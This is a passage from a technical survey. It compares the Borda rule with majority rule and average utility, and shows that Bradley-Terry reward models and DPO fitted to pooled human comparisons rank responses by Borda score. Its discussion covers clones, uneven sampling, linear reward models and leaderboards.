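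A defender of majority rule can reply that this is the wrong version of consistency. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts as few individual pairwise preferences as possible, and it always puts the Condorcet winner first if there is one. It also satisfies consistency for whole rankings, so a ranking that is best for two groups separately is best for both together. The example does not violate this condition, because the best ranking for the ten people is a, b, c, which is not among the best rankings for the nine. Young's theorem is therefore a good argument for Borda only if we want consistency to apply to winners.

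Nitzan and Rubinstein's *A further characterization of Borda ranking method* extends the axiomatic case for the Borda rule to people whose preferences are not transitive. It replaces faithfulness with monotonicity, which roughly requires that extra support for an option not hurt it. The theorem suits preference datasets because labelers compare pairs of responses, and their answers may not form a ranking.

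### Arrow's independence condition

In 1950, Kenneth Arrow asked which rules can turn any set of individual rankings into a social ranking. He required that the social ranking put x above y whenever everyone prefers x to y, and that no single person always get their way. He also required independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the social ranking of x and y may depend only on how each person ranks x against y. Arrow proved that no rule for three or more options satisfies all these conditions.

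The Borda rule violates only IIA. In an example of Maskin's, 45% of people rank x above z above y, and 55% rank y above x above z. With points of 2, 1 and 0, x averages 1.45 and y averages 1.10. If the 45% move z from second place to last, y rises to 1.55 and overtakes x, although nobody has changed how they rank x against y.

Maskin argues that this change is reasonable. As he sees it, the point of IIA is to prevent spoilers and vote splitting. He illustrates the problem with three candidates from the 2016 Republican primaries:

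| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

Plurality elects Trump, although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first places that would otherwise go to Kasich. But in the other example, z takes no first places from anyone. The 45% place z between x and y, which suggests that they see a substantial difference between x and y, and a rule that satisfies IIA cannot use that evidence.

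Maskin's modified condition allows the social ranking of x and y to depend also on how many options each person places between them. Plurality still violates this condition, because if the 25% move Rubio from first place to last, Kasich wins even though nobody has changed the number of candidates between Kasich and Trump.

His theorem is that Borda is the only continuous rule that satisfies the modified condition and five others. The first three are that the rule works for every set of rankings, treats people alike, and treats options alike. The fourth, positive responsiveness, requires that when somebody moves x up relative to y, x does not fall relative to y in the social ranking, and that if the two were tied, x now ranks above y. The fifth, ranking consistency, requires that if several groups separately arrive at the same strict ranking, its top option also comes top when the groups are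 combined. Continuity means that a tiny shift in population shares cannot reverse a strict social preference.

A special case shows where the equal spacing comes from. Suppose one third of people have each of the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. If society ranked x above y, then renaming the options would also put y above z and z above x, which is a cycle. Ranking y above x would give a cycle too, so x and y must tie. Two thirds of these people place x one step above y, and one third place y two steps above x. By the modified condition, x and y tie in every population with the same proportions. If the proportions change but everyone still places either x one step above y or y two steps above x, then by positive responsiveness x beats y when more than two thirds place x above y, and loses when fewer do.

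So one person's two-step preference cancels two people's opposing one-step preferences, as under Borda. Maskin observes that none of his axioms mentions comparisons between people, yet an exchange rate between people follows from them. That rate comes from symmetry, not from evidence about how much anybody gains or loses.

Maskin stresses that ranking consistency is a mild condition. Instant-runoff voting and Kemeny's rule both satisfy it, so the modified independence condition is what distinguishes Borda from other familiar rules. But the theorem fails without ranking consistency. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three options that satisfy the modified condition and the other standard requirements but are far from Borda. Maskin also assumes a continuum of voters and leaves finite electorates as an open question. *Good election rules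 with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version of his theorem for finitely many voters and more than three options.

### Are rank gaps evidence of intensity?

Maskin's defence depends on the claim that ranking an option z between x and y indicates a larger utility gap between x and y. He proves this for a spectator who knows a person's ranking but nothing else that distinguishes the options. The utilities are then exchangeable, meaning that before the spectator learns the ranking, any assignment of the same three numbers to x, y and z is equally likely.

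Suppose the three utilities are 10, 3 and 2, and x is preferred to y. If z is between x and y, the gap between their utilities is 10 − 2 = 8. If z is below both, the gap is 10 − 3 = 7, and if z is above both, it is 3 − 2 = 1. The first gap is the sum of the other two, so it is twice their average, and the same is true for any three numbers. So with three options, a two-step preference is on average twice as strong as a one-step preference, which agrees with the Borda points.

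This argument does not show that first and second place are as far apart as second and third. In the example, one gap is 7 and the other is 1. Maskin acknowledges that the spectator cannot tell which gap is larger on average without knowing more about the distribution of utilities.

The right spacing depends on that distribution. *On the Justice of Decision Rules* studies people with comparable cardinal utilities and finds that the best utilitarian voting rule depends on the "culture" of the society. If utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, the expected gaps are equal and Borda's spacing is the best guess. If utilities instead follow an exponential distribution, with most options mediocre and a few excellent, the expected gap between first and second place among three options is twice the gap between second and third, so points of 3, 1 and 0 fit better. With these points, option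 a in the three-option profile averages 1.8 and option b averages 1.6, so a wins.

Rank gaps are also misleading in that profile because the same gap can reflect different utility differences for different people. The 60% who like a best rank b second, although they value a 7 units more, while the 30% who like b best rank c between b and a, although they value b only 3 units more than a. Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, describe the utilities implied by a scoring rule as "arbitrary" and point out that everyone is assumed to share them.

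Maskin argues that we can test whether someone prefers x to y by offering them the choice, but that no similar test exists for how strongly they prefer it. Choices between lotteries do yield cardinal numbers, but he agrees with Sen, in the debate with Harsanyi, that attitudes to risk are different from strength of preference. He adds that people who report intensities have a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two options. This is a good argument for using ranks in an election, but it is weaker for a paid labeling project, where developers can repeat questions or ask for ratings, and where most labelers have little to gain from a particular result.

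Many people seem to read ranks as Maskin suggests. *Interpreting the Will of the People* reports an experiment on how people think a group should combine its members' rankings. Few subjects followed majority rule, many favoured rules that promote compromise, and they inferred cardinal utilities from ranks to judge how much each person would sacrifice. So Borda's way of reading rankings is intuitive, but the experiment did not test whether the inferred utilities are accurate.

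### Overruling a majority

Option a in the three-option profile is not only the Condorcet winner but the first choice of 60% of people, and it still loses. How large a majority can Borda overrule? Suppose that a share $p$ of people rank x first and y second, and everyone else ranks y first and x last. Each member of the majority gives x one point more than y, and each member of the minority gives y $m-1$ points more than x. So y wins whenever

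$$p < \frac{m-1}{m}.$$

With three options, the Borda rule can reject an option that nearly two thirds of people rank first. That share rises to nearly 90% with ten options and nearly 99% with a hundred.

Borda's defenders see this as respect for intensity. In one of Nitzan and Nitzan's examples, six of eleven voters rank x first out of five options, but the other five rank it last. Option t is first for those five and second for the six. Under the Borda rule, t beats x by 38 points to 24. The majority gets its second choice and the minority avoids its worst option, so t looks like a sensible compromise.

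The Borda rule is also a compromise between majority rule and average utility. With two options, it is the same as majority rule. With $m > 2$ options, a minority can prevail if its members rank the options far enough apart, but each of them can offset at most $m-1$ members of the majority. Average utility has no such limit, so one person with enormous utilities can outweigh everybody else. With three options, 10% of people can never overrule the other 90% under Borda. This protection weakens as the number of options grows, and a language model has a huge number of possible responses.

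The Borda rule also never ranks a Condorcet winner last. A Condorcet winner has a win probability above one half against every opponent, so its Borda score is above one half, which is the average score over all options. By the same reasoning, an option that loses to every other by a majority never comes first, although plurality can elect it.

Nitzan and Nitzan try to measure whether the compromise is worth it. When majority rule and Borda disagree about a pair of options, they define the cost of majority rule as the rejected option's lead in Borda points, divided by that option's total points. They define the cost of Borda as the overruled majority's lead in votes, divided by the number of voters in that majority. In the example with eleven voters, the cost of majority rule is 14/38 (0.37) and the cost of Borda is 1/6 (0.17), so they favour Borda there.

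Across 100,000 simulated profiles, however, Borda had the higher expected cost for every tested combination of three to ten options and three to fifty-one voters. Its expected cost ranged from 1.10 times the other rule's, with three options and fifty-one voters, to 3.06 times, with ten options and three voters. The rules disagreed on only 2% to 10% of pairs.

These ratios are weak evidence against Borda, because the two costs have no common scale. Awarding points from 5 down to 1, instead of 4 down to 0, leaves every Borda ranking the same but lowers the cost of majority rule in the example from 0.37 to 0.29. By the same kind of measure, plurality does better than majority rule, even though plurality ignores everything below a voter's first place. Nitzan and Nitzan also measure intensity by Borda points, so their results cannot show how well either rule serves people's actual utilities.

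### Adding and copying options

If we remove c from the three-option profile, a beats b by 60 to 40. In practice, violating IIA means that including an option that comes last can change which of the others wins.

If everyone ranked c last, a would have a mean of 1.6 points and b would have 1.4. When 30% of people move c between b and a, a loses 0.3 points and b loses nothing, so b takes the lead. When another 10% move c to first place, a and b each lose 0.1 points, so their order stays the same. Maskin would not call c a spoiler, because the reversal comes from people who place c between the other two. But the reversal is an improvement only if those people really have stronger preferences between a and b, and in this profile they do not. Average utility avoids this reversal as long as people's utilities for a and b stay the same when c appears.

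Near-copies, which voting theorists call clones, are a worse problem because they carry almost no information. Suppose a and b are the only options, and 60% of people prefer a. Now add a slightly worse version of b, which everyone ranks directly below b. The mean points of a and b become 1.2 and 1.4, so b wins. If only 10% preferred b, nine such copies would be enough to make it win.

Copies that are exactly as good have a different effect. Labelers are equally likely to choose either of two identical responses, so b gains nothing from facing its own copies. But the copies still change the comparison distribution, because every other option now faces b or a copy of it more often. In the three-option profile, adding two exact copies of b lowers its Borda score to 0.56 and raises a's to 0.58, so b loses the lead.

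Halpern and colleagues explain that this matters for language models because a model's responses to a prompt concentrate around a few meanings and styles, so near-copies are common. Labelers may slightly prefer some near-copies to others, but the reward model usually isn't meant to capture those preferences. Under idealised conditions, a fitted reward model follows the Borda ordering, so it is also sensitive to how many near-copies the language model happened to produce.

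*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) turns this concern into a requirement. A training method is robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the learned rewards by as little as we like. This is stricter than the usual condition in voting theory, which requires only the winner to be stable, not the whole reward function. Standard reward learning violates the requirement. Halpern and colleagues describe a modified loss that satisfies it by weighting responses so that a cluster of similar ones does not gain influence merely from its size. The guarantee holds only if similar responses have similar win probabilities, and it depends on how the distance between responses is measured. If the measure treats a correct answer and the same answer with one wrong digit as near-copies, the loss will give them too little weight as separate options.

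Maskin could reply, in defence of the unweighted rule, that exchangeability is reasonable if society chooses a rule long before it knows the options. Even if the options later turn out to be very different, nobody can tell them apart in advance. Developers also choose a training method before they see most of the responses. But they can measure similarity once the responses exist, and a rule can specify in advance how to use that information.

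Weighting the responses means giving up part of the axiomatic case for the Borda rule. Maskin's condition counts the options between x and y regardless of what they are, so ten near-copies count as much as ten unrelated responses. A weighted rule violates this condition but keeps the percentile interpretation, with each person's percentiles measured against the weighted set of responses.

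## Why a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks by Borda score

A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the responses to a prompt by their Borda scores, even though the developer never computes those scores. The two rankings match exactly if the data are unlimited, the reward model can give each response any score, and the two responses in every pair are drawn independently from the same comparison distribution.

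Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Anderson and colleagues published something close to the modern statement in 2009. Rajkumar and Agarwal explored related results on ranking from pairwise data in 2014, but did not consider differences between people that the data don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the version that allows for such differences, which is the one that applies to pooled labelers.

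### From the loss to the ordering

Fix one prompt, and let $p$ be the pooled probability that a random labeler prefers response $x$ to response $z$. If the reward model puts $x$ ahead of $z$ by $d = r(x) - r(z)$, the average loss on this pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

The derivative of $\log \sigma(d)$ is $1-\sigma(d)$, and the derivative of $\log(1-\sigma(d))$ is $-\sigma(d)$. The derivative of the loss is therefore

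$$-p\,(1-\sigma(d)) + (1-p)\,\sigma(d) = \sigma(d) - p,$$

which is the predicted win probability minus the observed one. Raising $r(x)$ a little lowers the loss on this pair if the model predicts too few wins for $x$, and increases it if the model predicts too many.

But $x$ has many opponents, and raising $r(x)$ changes its lead over all of them at once. At the minimum of the total loss, the errors must cancel out on average:

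$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(x)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[p(x \succ z)\big] = B(x).$$

So the model's predicted win rate for $x$ against a random opponent equals the observed win rate, which is the Borda score.

Let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - r(z))]$ be the predicted win rate of an option with reward $t$. Every option is compared with alternatives drawn from the same distribution $D$, so the same $f$ applies to each, and the equation becomes $B(x) = f(r(x))$. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, so is $f$. One option therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted reward.

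This argument holds regardless of why people chose as they did. The pooled probabilities could come from labelers who disagree, one inconsistent labeler, or labelers who followed different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat all of these as hidden context, meaning anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model.

The choice of the logistic function, however, does matter. If we replace $\sigma$ with another function that turns reward gaps into probabilities, such as the cumulative normal distribution, the derivative for each pair gains an extra factor that depends on the predicted probability. The derivative is still zero when prediction and observation agree, but errors on different pairs are weighted unequally, so the predicted win total need not match the observed one.

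### Right totals, wrong pairs

The three-option profile shows that the theorem does not require a close fit. With noise-free answers and uniform comparisons, the fitted rewards are about 1.03 for a and 1.17 for b when the reward of c is set to 0.

| Comparison | Observed share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| a preferred to b | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| a preferred to c | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| b preferred to c | 0.90 | 0.76 |

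The model's prediction for every pair is off by about 0.14, and it wrongly predicts that most people prefer b to a. But each option's predicted total matches its observed total. Option a has 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 observed wins and 0.46 + 0.74 = 1.20 predicted wins, and b has 1.30 of each.

No set of rewards can fit all three pairs exactly. To match the first and third rows, a would have to lead b by 0.41 and b would have to lead c by 2.20. Then a would lead c by 2.60, which implies that 93% of people prefer a to c, but only 60% do. Minimising the loss spreads the errors across the pairs so that each option's predicted total matches its observed total.

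The theorem covers the order of the rewards but not the gaps between them. Suppose there are only two options, and the share of people who prefer the first one rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. The first option's Borda score rises only from 0.70 to 0.745 to 0.7495, while its lead in fitted reward grows from 2.2 to 4.6 to 6.9. The rewards also don't measure average utility. In the three-option profile, b has the highest reward even though a has the highest average utility.

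Pooled comparisons also limit which other voting rules a developer could use. Suppose one person ranks b above a above c, and another ranks c above a above b. Their votes on each pair split one to one. The same happens if they rank a above b above c and c above b above a. Option a has no first places in the first case and one in the second, so a developer can't compute plurality, which counts first places, from the pairwise shares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only positional scoring rule that these shares determine. The shares also determine some rules of other kinds, including the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many opponents they beat by a majority.

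### DPO and the trained policy

Shirali and colleagues extend the theorem to DPO in their Proposition 4.2. If the policy can be any distribution over the responses, the differences between its implied scores $\lambda \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ can take any values, so minimising DPO's loss is the same problem as fitting an unrestricted reward model. With unlimited data, the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ therefore orders the responses by Borda score.

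The ratio shows how much training has changed a response's probability, not how probable the response is. Suppose labelers compare the three options equally often, but the reference policy produces a, b and c with probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%. With λ = 1, the trained policy produces them about 73%, 14% and 13% of the time. Option b has gained the most in proportion because it has the highest Borda score, but a is still by far the most common. With λ = 0.1, a falls to 58% and b rises to 42%. As λ approaches zero, the policy produces only b. This is why Gölz and colleagues equate RLHF with the Borda rule only when nothing keeps the policy near the reference policy. Keeping it near the reference policy also makes the welfare guarantees worse.

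The reference policy can affect the result earlier, too. If developers use it to generate the responses that labelers compare, it is also the comparison distribution, so a response's score depends on how often labelers prefer it to what the model already tends to produce.

DPO's probability ratios reflect the uneven gaps between the fitted rewards. Shirali and colleagues note that a related method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the Borda score as its objective. With the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy, equal gaps in Borda score produce equal gaps in the logarithm of the probability ratio. IPO therefore avoids the very large gap that a nearly unanimous preference creates under DPO, but it aggregates people's preferences into the same ranking.

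### Two experiments

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data, for which they knew everyone's utilities. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1. If an option $x$ is below 0.8, everyone values it at $x$. If it is 0.8 or higher, half of the people value it at $2x$ and the other half at 0.

Average utility is $x$ throughout, because half of $2x$ is $x$, so the best option on average is 1. The Borda scores are quite different:

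- **Below 0.8.** The option beats every smaller number, which is a share $x$ of all options. It also beats the top fifth of options for the half of people who value those at 0. Its Borda score is $x + 0.1$, which climbs to 0.9 just below 0.8.
- **From 0.8 upwards.** For half of the people, the option beats every smaller number. For the other half, it ties with the rest of the top fifth and loses to almost everything else, which is worth 0.1. Its Borda score is $(x + 0.1)/2$, which is 0.45 at 0.8 and 0.55 at 1.

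The option with the highest average utility has the same Borda score as option 0.45, whose average utility is less than half as large. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores, even where these differ from average utility. This confirms that the theorem describes an actual fit well when its conditions nearly hold, but the data were designed to meet most of those conditions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' second experiment is closer to practice but a less direct test. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which labelers judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When one reward model learns from both halves, the criterion the labelers used is hidden context. But the harmlessness half consisted mostly of provocative prompts, so the model could guess the criterion from the prompt. To hide the criterion better, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half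 of the data by the other criterion.

They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for one trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to Borda aggregation, in which a response's large lead in helpfulness can outweigh its harm. The explanation is plausible, but many ways of combining two objectives would produce an intermediate rate, and the experiment did not compare the rewards with measured Borda scores.

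### When the comparisons are uneven

Even when every condition holds, the ordering depends on how often each option appears as an opponent. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people, whose answers follow the Bradley-Terry model:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| **Average utility** | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

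If $y_1$ and $y_2$ appear equally often, $y_2$ has the highest Borda score when $y_3$ makes up 2% of the draws, but $y_1$ does when $y_3$ makes up 4%. This happens because $y_2$ only narrowly beats $y_1$, while $y_1$ does better against $y_3$, so a small increase in the share of comparisons with $y_3$ changes the winner. The example already assumes unlimited data, so collecting more would not remove this dependence on sampling. Average utility does not depend on how often each option is sampled.

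The theorem itself fails if the two options in a pair are not independent draws. In the earlier three-option profile, suppose labelers compare a with b and b with c equally often, but never a with c. The reward model can then fit both pairs exactly by placing a 0.41 above b and b 2.20 above c, so it ranks a first. But b wins 65% of its comparisons and a wins 60%, so the rewards follow neither the win rates in the data nor the Borda scores under uniform sampling.

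The proof fails at the function $f$ because a is compared only with b, while b is compared with both other options, so a given reward no longer implies the same predicted win rate for every option. The model corrects for the strength of the opponents, as a chess rating does. This correction is exact if everyone shares one utility function and answers by the Bradley-Terry formula. If people have different utility functions, the result depends on which pairs the developers chose. If labelers had compared a with b and a with c, but never b with c, the fit would have given b and c equal rewards, although 90% of people prefer b. Gölz and colleagues find that RLHF also loses its worst-case welfare guarantee when the pairs are correlated.

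Limited data cause similar problems by accident. If every pair appears equally often in a finite dataset, the fitted model still ranks options by their win totals in that dataset, and the only errors are sampling errors in those totals. If some pairs happen to appear more often, the model also adjusts for the strength of each option's opponents, so its ranking can differ from the ranking by win rate even within the sample. Language models are an extreme case because a typical prompt has only a few labeled responses out of an enormous number of possible ones, so most of the ranking comes from generalisation. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and a wider population than the labelers.

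There may also be no finite best fit. If one option wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as its reward rises. Gölz and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each option beats every other at least once. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared rewards. Under uniform comparisons, this adds a multiple of $t$ to $f(t)$. The function is still strictly increasing and the same for every option, so the rewards are smaller but keep the Borda order. If some options appear more often than others, the argument works only if the penalty on each reward is weighted in proportion to how often that option appears.

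### One label per pair, or a majority vote

The theorem assumes that the data contain the share of people who prefer each option. But *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) observes that usually at most one labeler judges each pair, so any recorded share is 0 or 1. The paper shows that the reward model satisfies Condorcet consistency on such data, meaning it gives the highest reward to the Condorcet winner if there is one. It offers this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice even though Borda violates Condorcet consistency.

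By the Borda theorem, the fitted rewards rank options by total wins when every pair is compared equally often. If one option in each pair wins every comparison, an option's total wins are proportional to the number of opponents it beats, so the Borda and Copeland orders are the same. A Condorcet winner beats every opponent and therefore comes first.

With one label per pair, however, this is the Condorcet winner among the labels, which may not be the Condorcet winner in the population. Suppose a different random person judges each pair in the three-option profile. Option a beats both others with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and option b does so with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The labels are therefore as likely to make b the Condorcet winner as a, although a majority of the population prefers a to each of the others.

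The result also weakens when a reward model generalises across prompts. Given thousands of similar prompts, each with three responses like a, b and c and a single label per pair, a model that memorised every label would follow the Copeland rule on each prompt. A model that treated the prompts alike would average the labels, estimate shares close to 0.60, 0.60 and 0.90, and rank b first. Developers want reward models to generalise, so the Borda result is probably the better guide to what these models learn from single labels.

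If many labelers judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's answer, the labels reflect the population's majorities, and the reward model follows the Copeland rule instead of the Borda rule. Xiao and colleagues recommend majority voting when a pair has several labels. In the three-option profile, the Copeland rule ranks option a first, which is also the utilitarian choice. But majority voting treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, so it discards some of the little evidence about intensity that noisy answers contain.

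It is hard to tell how common these practices are now. Halpern and colleagues reported in June 2026 that many prominent alignment projects take a majority vote before fitting the reward model and treat the remaining disagreement as noise. However, the work they cite includes a 2020 paper on summarisation and Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, so it is weak evidence about the newest models. Human comparisons are also only one part of current training, but the theorem does not require human labelers. If an AI judge supplies the comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model still ranks by Borda score, calculated from the judge's choices.

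### When the reward model cannot fit every score

So far each response could have any reward, independently of the others. A real reward model computes rewards from shared parameters, so changing one response's reward changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, in which each response has a list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. This corresponds to freezing a language model's internal representation of a response and training only a final linear layer.

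Ge and colleagues test two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the first gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and some set of weights can produce it. An unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit satisfies Pareto optimality, because an option that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda score, but it can violate pairwise majority consistency, as in the three-option profile. They prove that the linear version can violate both.

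The table gives a numerical example of the paper's construction, which uses three options and a near-copy of each. For 60% of people, utility is the first feature plus four times the second. For the other 40%, it is the negative of the first feature. People always choose the option with higher utility, and each pair of options appears equally often in the comparisons.

| Option | Features | Utility for 60% | Utility for 40% | Fitted reward |
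|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
| d′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| e | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| e′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| f′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| f | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers f′ to f, but the fitted reward of f′ is lower. The best-fitting weights are about 0.22 for the first feature and 0.09 for the second. Apart from the comparison of f′ with f, the majority always prefers the option with more of the first feature, which pushes that weight up. But f′ has slightly less of the first feature than f, so a positive weight on that feature lowers the reward of f′ relative to f. The features of f′ and f are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order hardly raises the loss, and fitting the other comparisons better lowers it by more.

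The example also violates pairwise majority consistency. The ranking of the 60% agrees with the majority on every pair. Weights of 1 and 4 would reproduce that ranking, but minimising the loss gives different weights.

Ge and colleagues prove the result for a wide class of convex loss functions, so replacing the logistic loss with another common one would not solve the problem. Using only the majority's preference on each pair can secure pairwise majority consistency, but they show that every linear rule that depends only on majority preferences violates Pareto optimality in some cases. Their alternative, a version of Copeland's rule with Pareto optimality built in, satisfies both axioms.

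These existence results do not show how often real reward models overrule a unanimous preference. The error in the table is only 0.02, which would matter only if training greatly magnified small gaps. Most developers can also train the representation along with the final layer, but the added freedom may not be enough to prevent the failure. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the failure to richer classes of reward model. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Hollender and Kraiczy also found a way to reweight the Bradley-Terry loss that restores both axioms.

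To examine whether a richer representation helps, that paper splits the model's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of the pooled shares, into information lost when the representation treats different responses as the same and disagreement that no single score can fit. For example, two thirds of people might prefer response A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A coarse representation may merge two of the responses and lose a real preference between them. A finer one separates all three, but no scores can fit these preferences exactly, because they would have to rise by $\ln 2$ at every step around the cycle and still return to where they started.

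In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total excess loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. A finer representation can reproduce every reward function that a coarser one allows, so with unlimited data and an unrestricted score function, the lowest achievable loss cannot rise as the representation becomes finer. The higher loss of the larger representations must therefore come from limits on the data, the training or the permitted scores. It does not show that a richer representation makes the Borda ordering less accurate, because a model can have a high loss and still order the options correctly. In the three-option profile, the unrestricted model mispredicts every pair but ranks the options exactly by Borda score.

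### Leaderboards

The theorem also applies to leaderboards, where the options are whole language models. Gölz and colleagues note that LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) fits one Bradley-Terry model to the votes of users with different preferences and tasks, so it in effect ranks the language models by Borda score.

Some of the theorem's conditions are more realistic for a leaderboard than for preference training. A leaderboard has far fewer options than a language model has possible responses, each option's score is a separate free parameter, and popular models can collect many votes. The operator's choice of pairs is a bigger concern. If new models appear more often, or if the operator tends to match models of similar strength, the pairs may not be independent draws, and the published order can differ from the order by Borda score.

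Suppose a, b and c in the three-option profile are language models. A leaderboard with uniform matching would rank b first, and its scores would imply that b beats a in 54% of votes, although a actually beats b in 60%. A reader choosing between these two models should look at the votes between them, not the difference in their overall scores. Because the Borda rule violates IIA, the order of a and b also depends on whether c is on the leaderboard. A company can therefore change the order of its competitors by submitting several versions of one model.

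Voters can exploit this dependence on other options. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people have long been known to gain, in some cases, from misreporting their preferences under the Borda rule, so labelers may have the same incentive. In the three-option profile, the 60% who like a best could pretend to prefer c to b. The share preferring b to c would fall from 90% to 30%, and a, b and c would have total wins of 1.2, 0.7 and 1.1. Option a would then come first, although nobody had changed a vote between a and b. Paid labelers usually have little to gain from this, but a company's supporters on a public leaderboard have more reason to try it if they can tell which model wrote which answer.

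## When the two criteria give the same ordering

The Borda and utilitarian orderings are the same if people disagree about every option in the same statistical pattern, or if their answers are very noisy compared with the differences in utility. In either case, a reward model that follows the Borda ordering also follows the utilitarian one. The two criteria can also agree in a weaker sense. Someone who knows only people's rankings can sometimes do no better, on average, than to follow the Borda rule, even though it will pick the wrong option in some cases.

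### The same pattern of disagreement for every option

We can split a person's utility for an option into the option's average utility and that person's deviation from it:

$$u_i(x) = \text{AvgUtil}(x) + \varepsilon_i(x).$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume in Theorem 3.2 that the deviations are independent between options and have the same distribution for each, and that the deviations for two options can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, which is true of normal and uniform distributions. If the conditions of the Borda theorem also hold, the fitted rewards rank the options by average utility.

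The proof shows that if x has a higher average utility than y, it also has a higher Borda score. It first compares x and y directly. A random person prefers y only if their deviations from the average utilities favour y by more than the gap between the averages. The two deviations have the same distribution, so they favour y no more often than they favour x, and x wins more than half the time. The proof then compares x and y with any other option z. The deviations of x and y vary in the same way, but x has a higher average, so it beats z at least as often as y does. Adding up the comparisons gives x the higher Borda score.

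The two criteria can give the same ordering even when people disagree widely. Suppose a, b and c keep their average utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2 from the three-option profile, but individual utilities are now normally distributed around those averages, with a standard deviation of 3 for every option. Then 77% of people prefer a to b, 83% prefer a to c, and 57% prefer b to c. The Borda scores are 0.70, 0.43 and 0.37, in the same order as the averages. In the original profile, the standard deviations are 4.9 for a, 0.6 for b and zero for c.

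The proof still works if the deviations also include momentary errors of judgement, as long as these errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option, as in the Bradley-Terry model. It also works if some people like everything more than others do, because a person's general level of enthusiasm cancels out of every comparison.

But many real disagreements do not fit this pattern. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because information about the grant divides people much more than ordinary advice does. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit by reading about the grant instead of something else, and 20% gain 10. The average gain is 1.2 units, but the grant information loses 80% of the comparisons. The artificial dataset with options from 0 to 1 doesn't fit either, since people agree about every option below 0.8 and disagree sharply about the rest.

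Shared tastes are a less obvious problem. Someone who likes one cautious answer probably likes others, so a person's deviations are not independent across answers. Suppose x, y and y′ have average utilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, each with normal deviations of standard deviation 3. If y and y′ are near-copies, each person's deviation is the same for both. Everyone then prefers y to y′, while x beats each of them with a probability of only 0.51 or 0.52. As a result, y has a Borda score of 0.66 and x has 0.51, although x has the highest average utility and every option has the same spread of opinion.

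Pooled comparisons can sometimes show that the assumption is false. If it holds, the share of people who prefer one option to another depends only on the gap between the two options' average utilities, and rises with that gap. A majority then prefers the option with the higher average in every pair, so the assumption is false if the Borda ordering conflicts with any majority. The shares must also be consistent across pairs. In the three-option profile, 60% prefer a to b and 90% prefer b to c, so at least 90% should prefer a to c, but only 60% do. Passing these tests proves little, however, because with two options any split of opinion passes, whatever the underlying utilities.

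### Noisy answers and small differences

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two criteria also agree if answers are noisy enough, whatever the pattern of disagreement. The reason is that the logistic function is almost a straight line near zero:

$$\sigma(t) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{t}{4} - \tfrac{t^3}{48} + \dots$$

Here $t$ is $\beta(u_i(x)-u_i(y))$. If we keep only the first two terms and average over people and opponents, we get

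$$B(x) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\beta}{4}\big(\text{AvgUtil}(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}[\text{AvgUtil}(y)]\big).$$

The average over opponents is the same for every option, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$B(x) - B(y) \approx \tfrac{\beta}{4}\big(\text{AvgUtil}(x) - \text{AvgUtil}(y)\big).$$

In this range, if one person cares ten times as much as another, their choice probabilities are ten times as far from 50%, so win rates depend on how much people care. Changing the comparison distribution also does not affect the order, because it shifts every score by the same amount.

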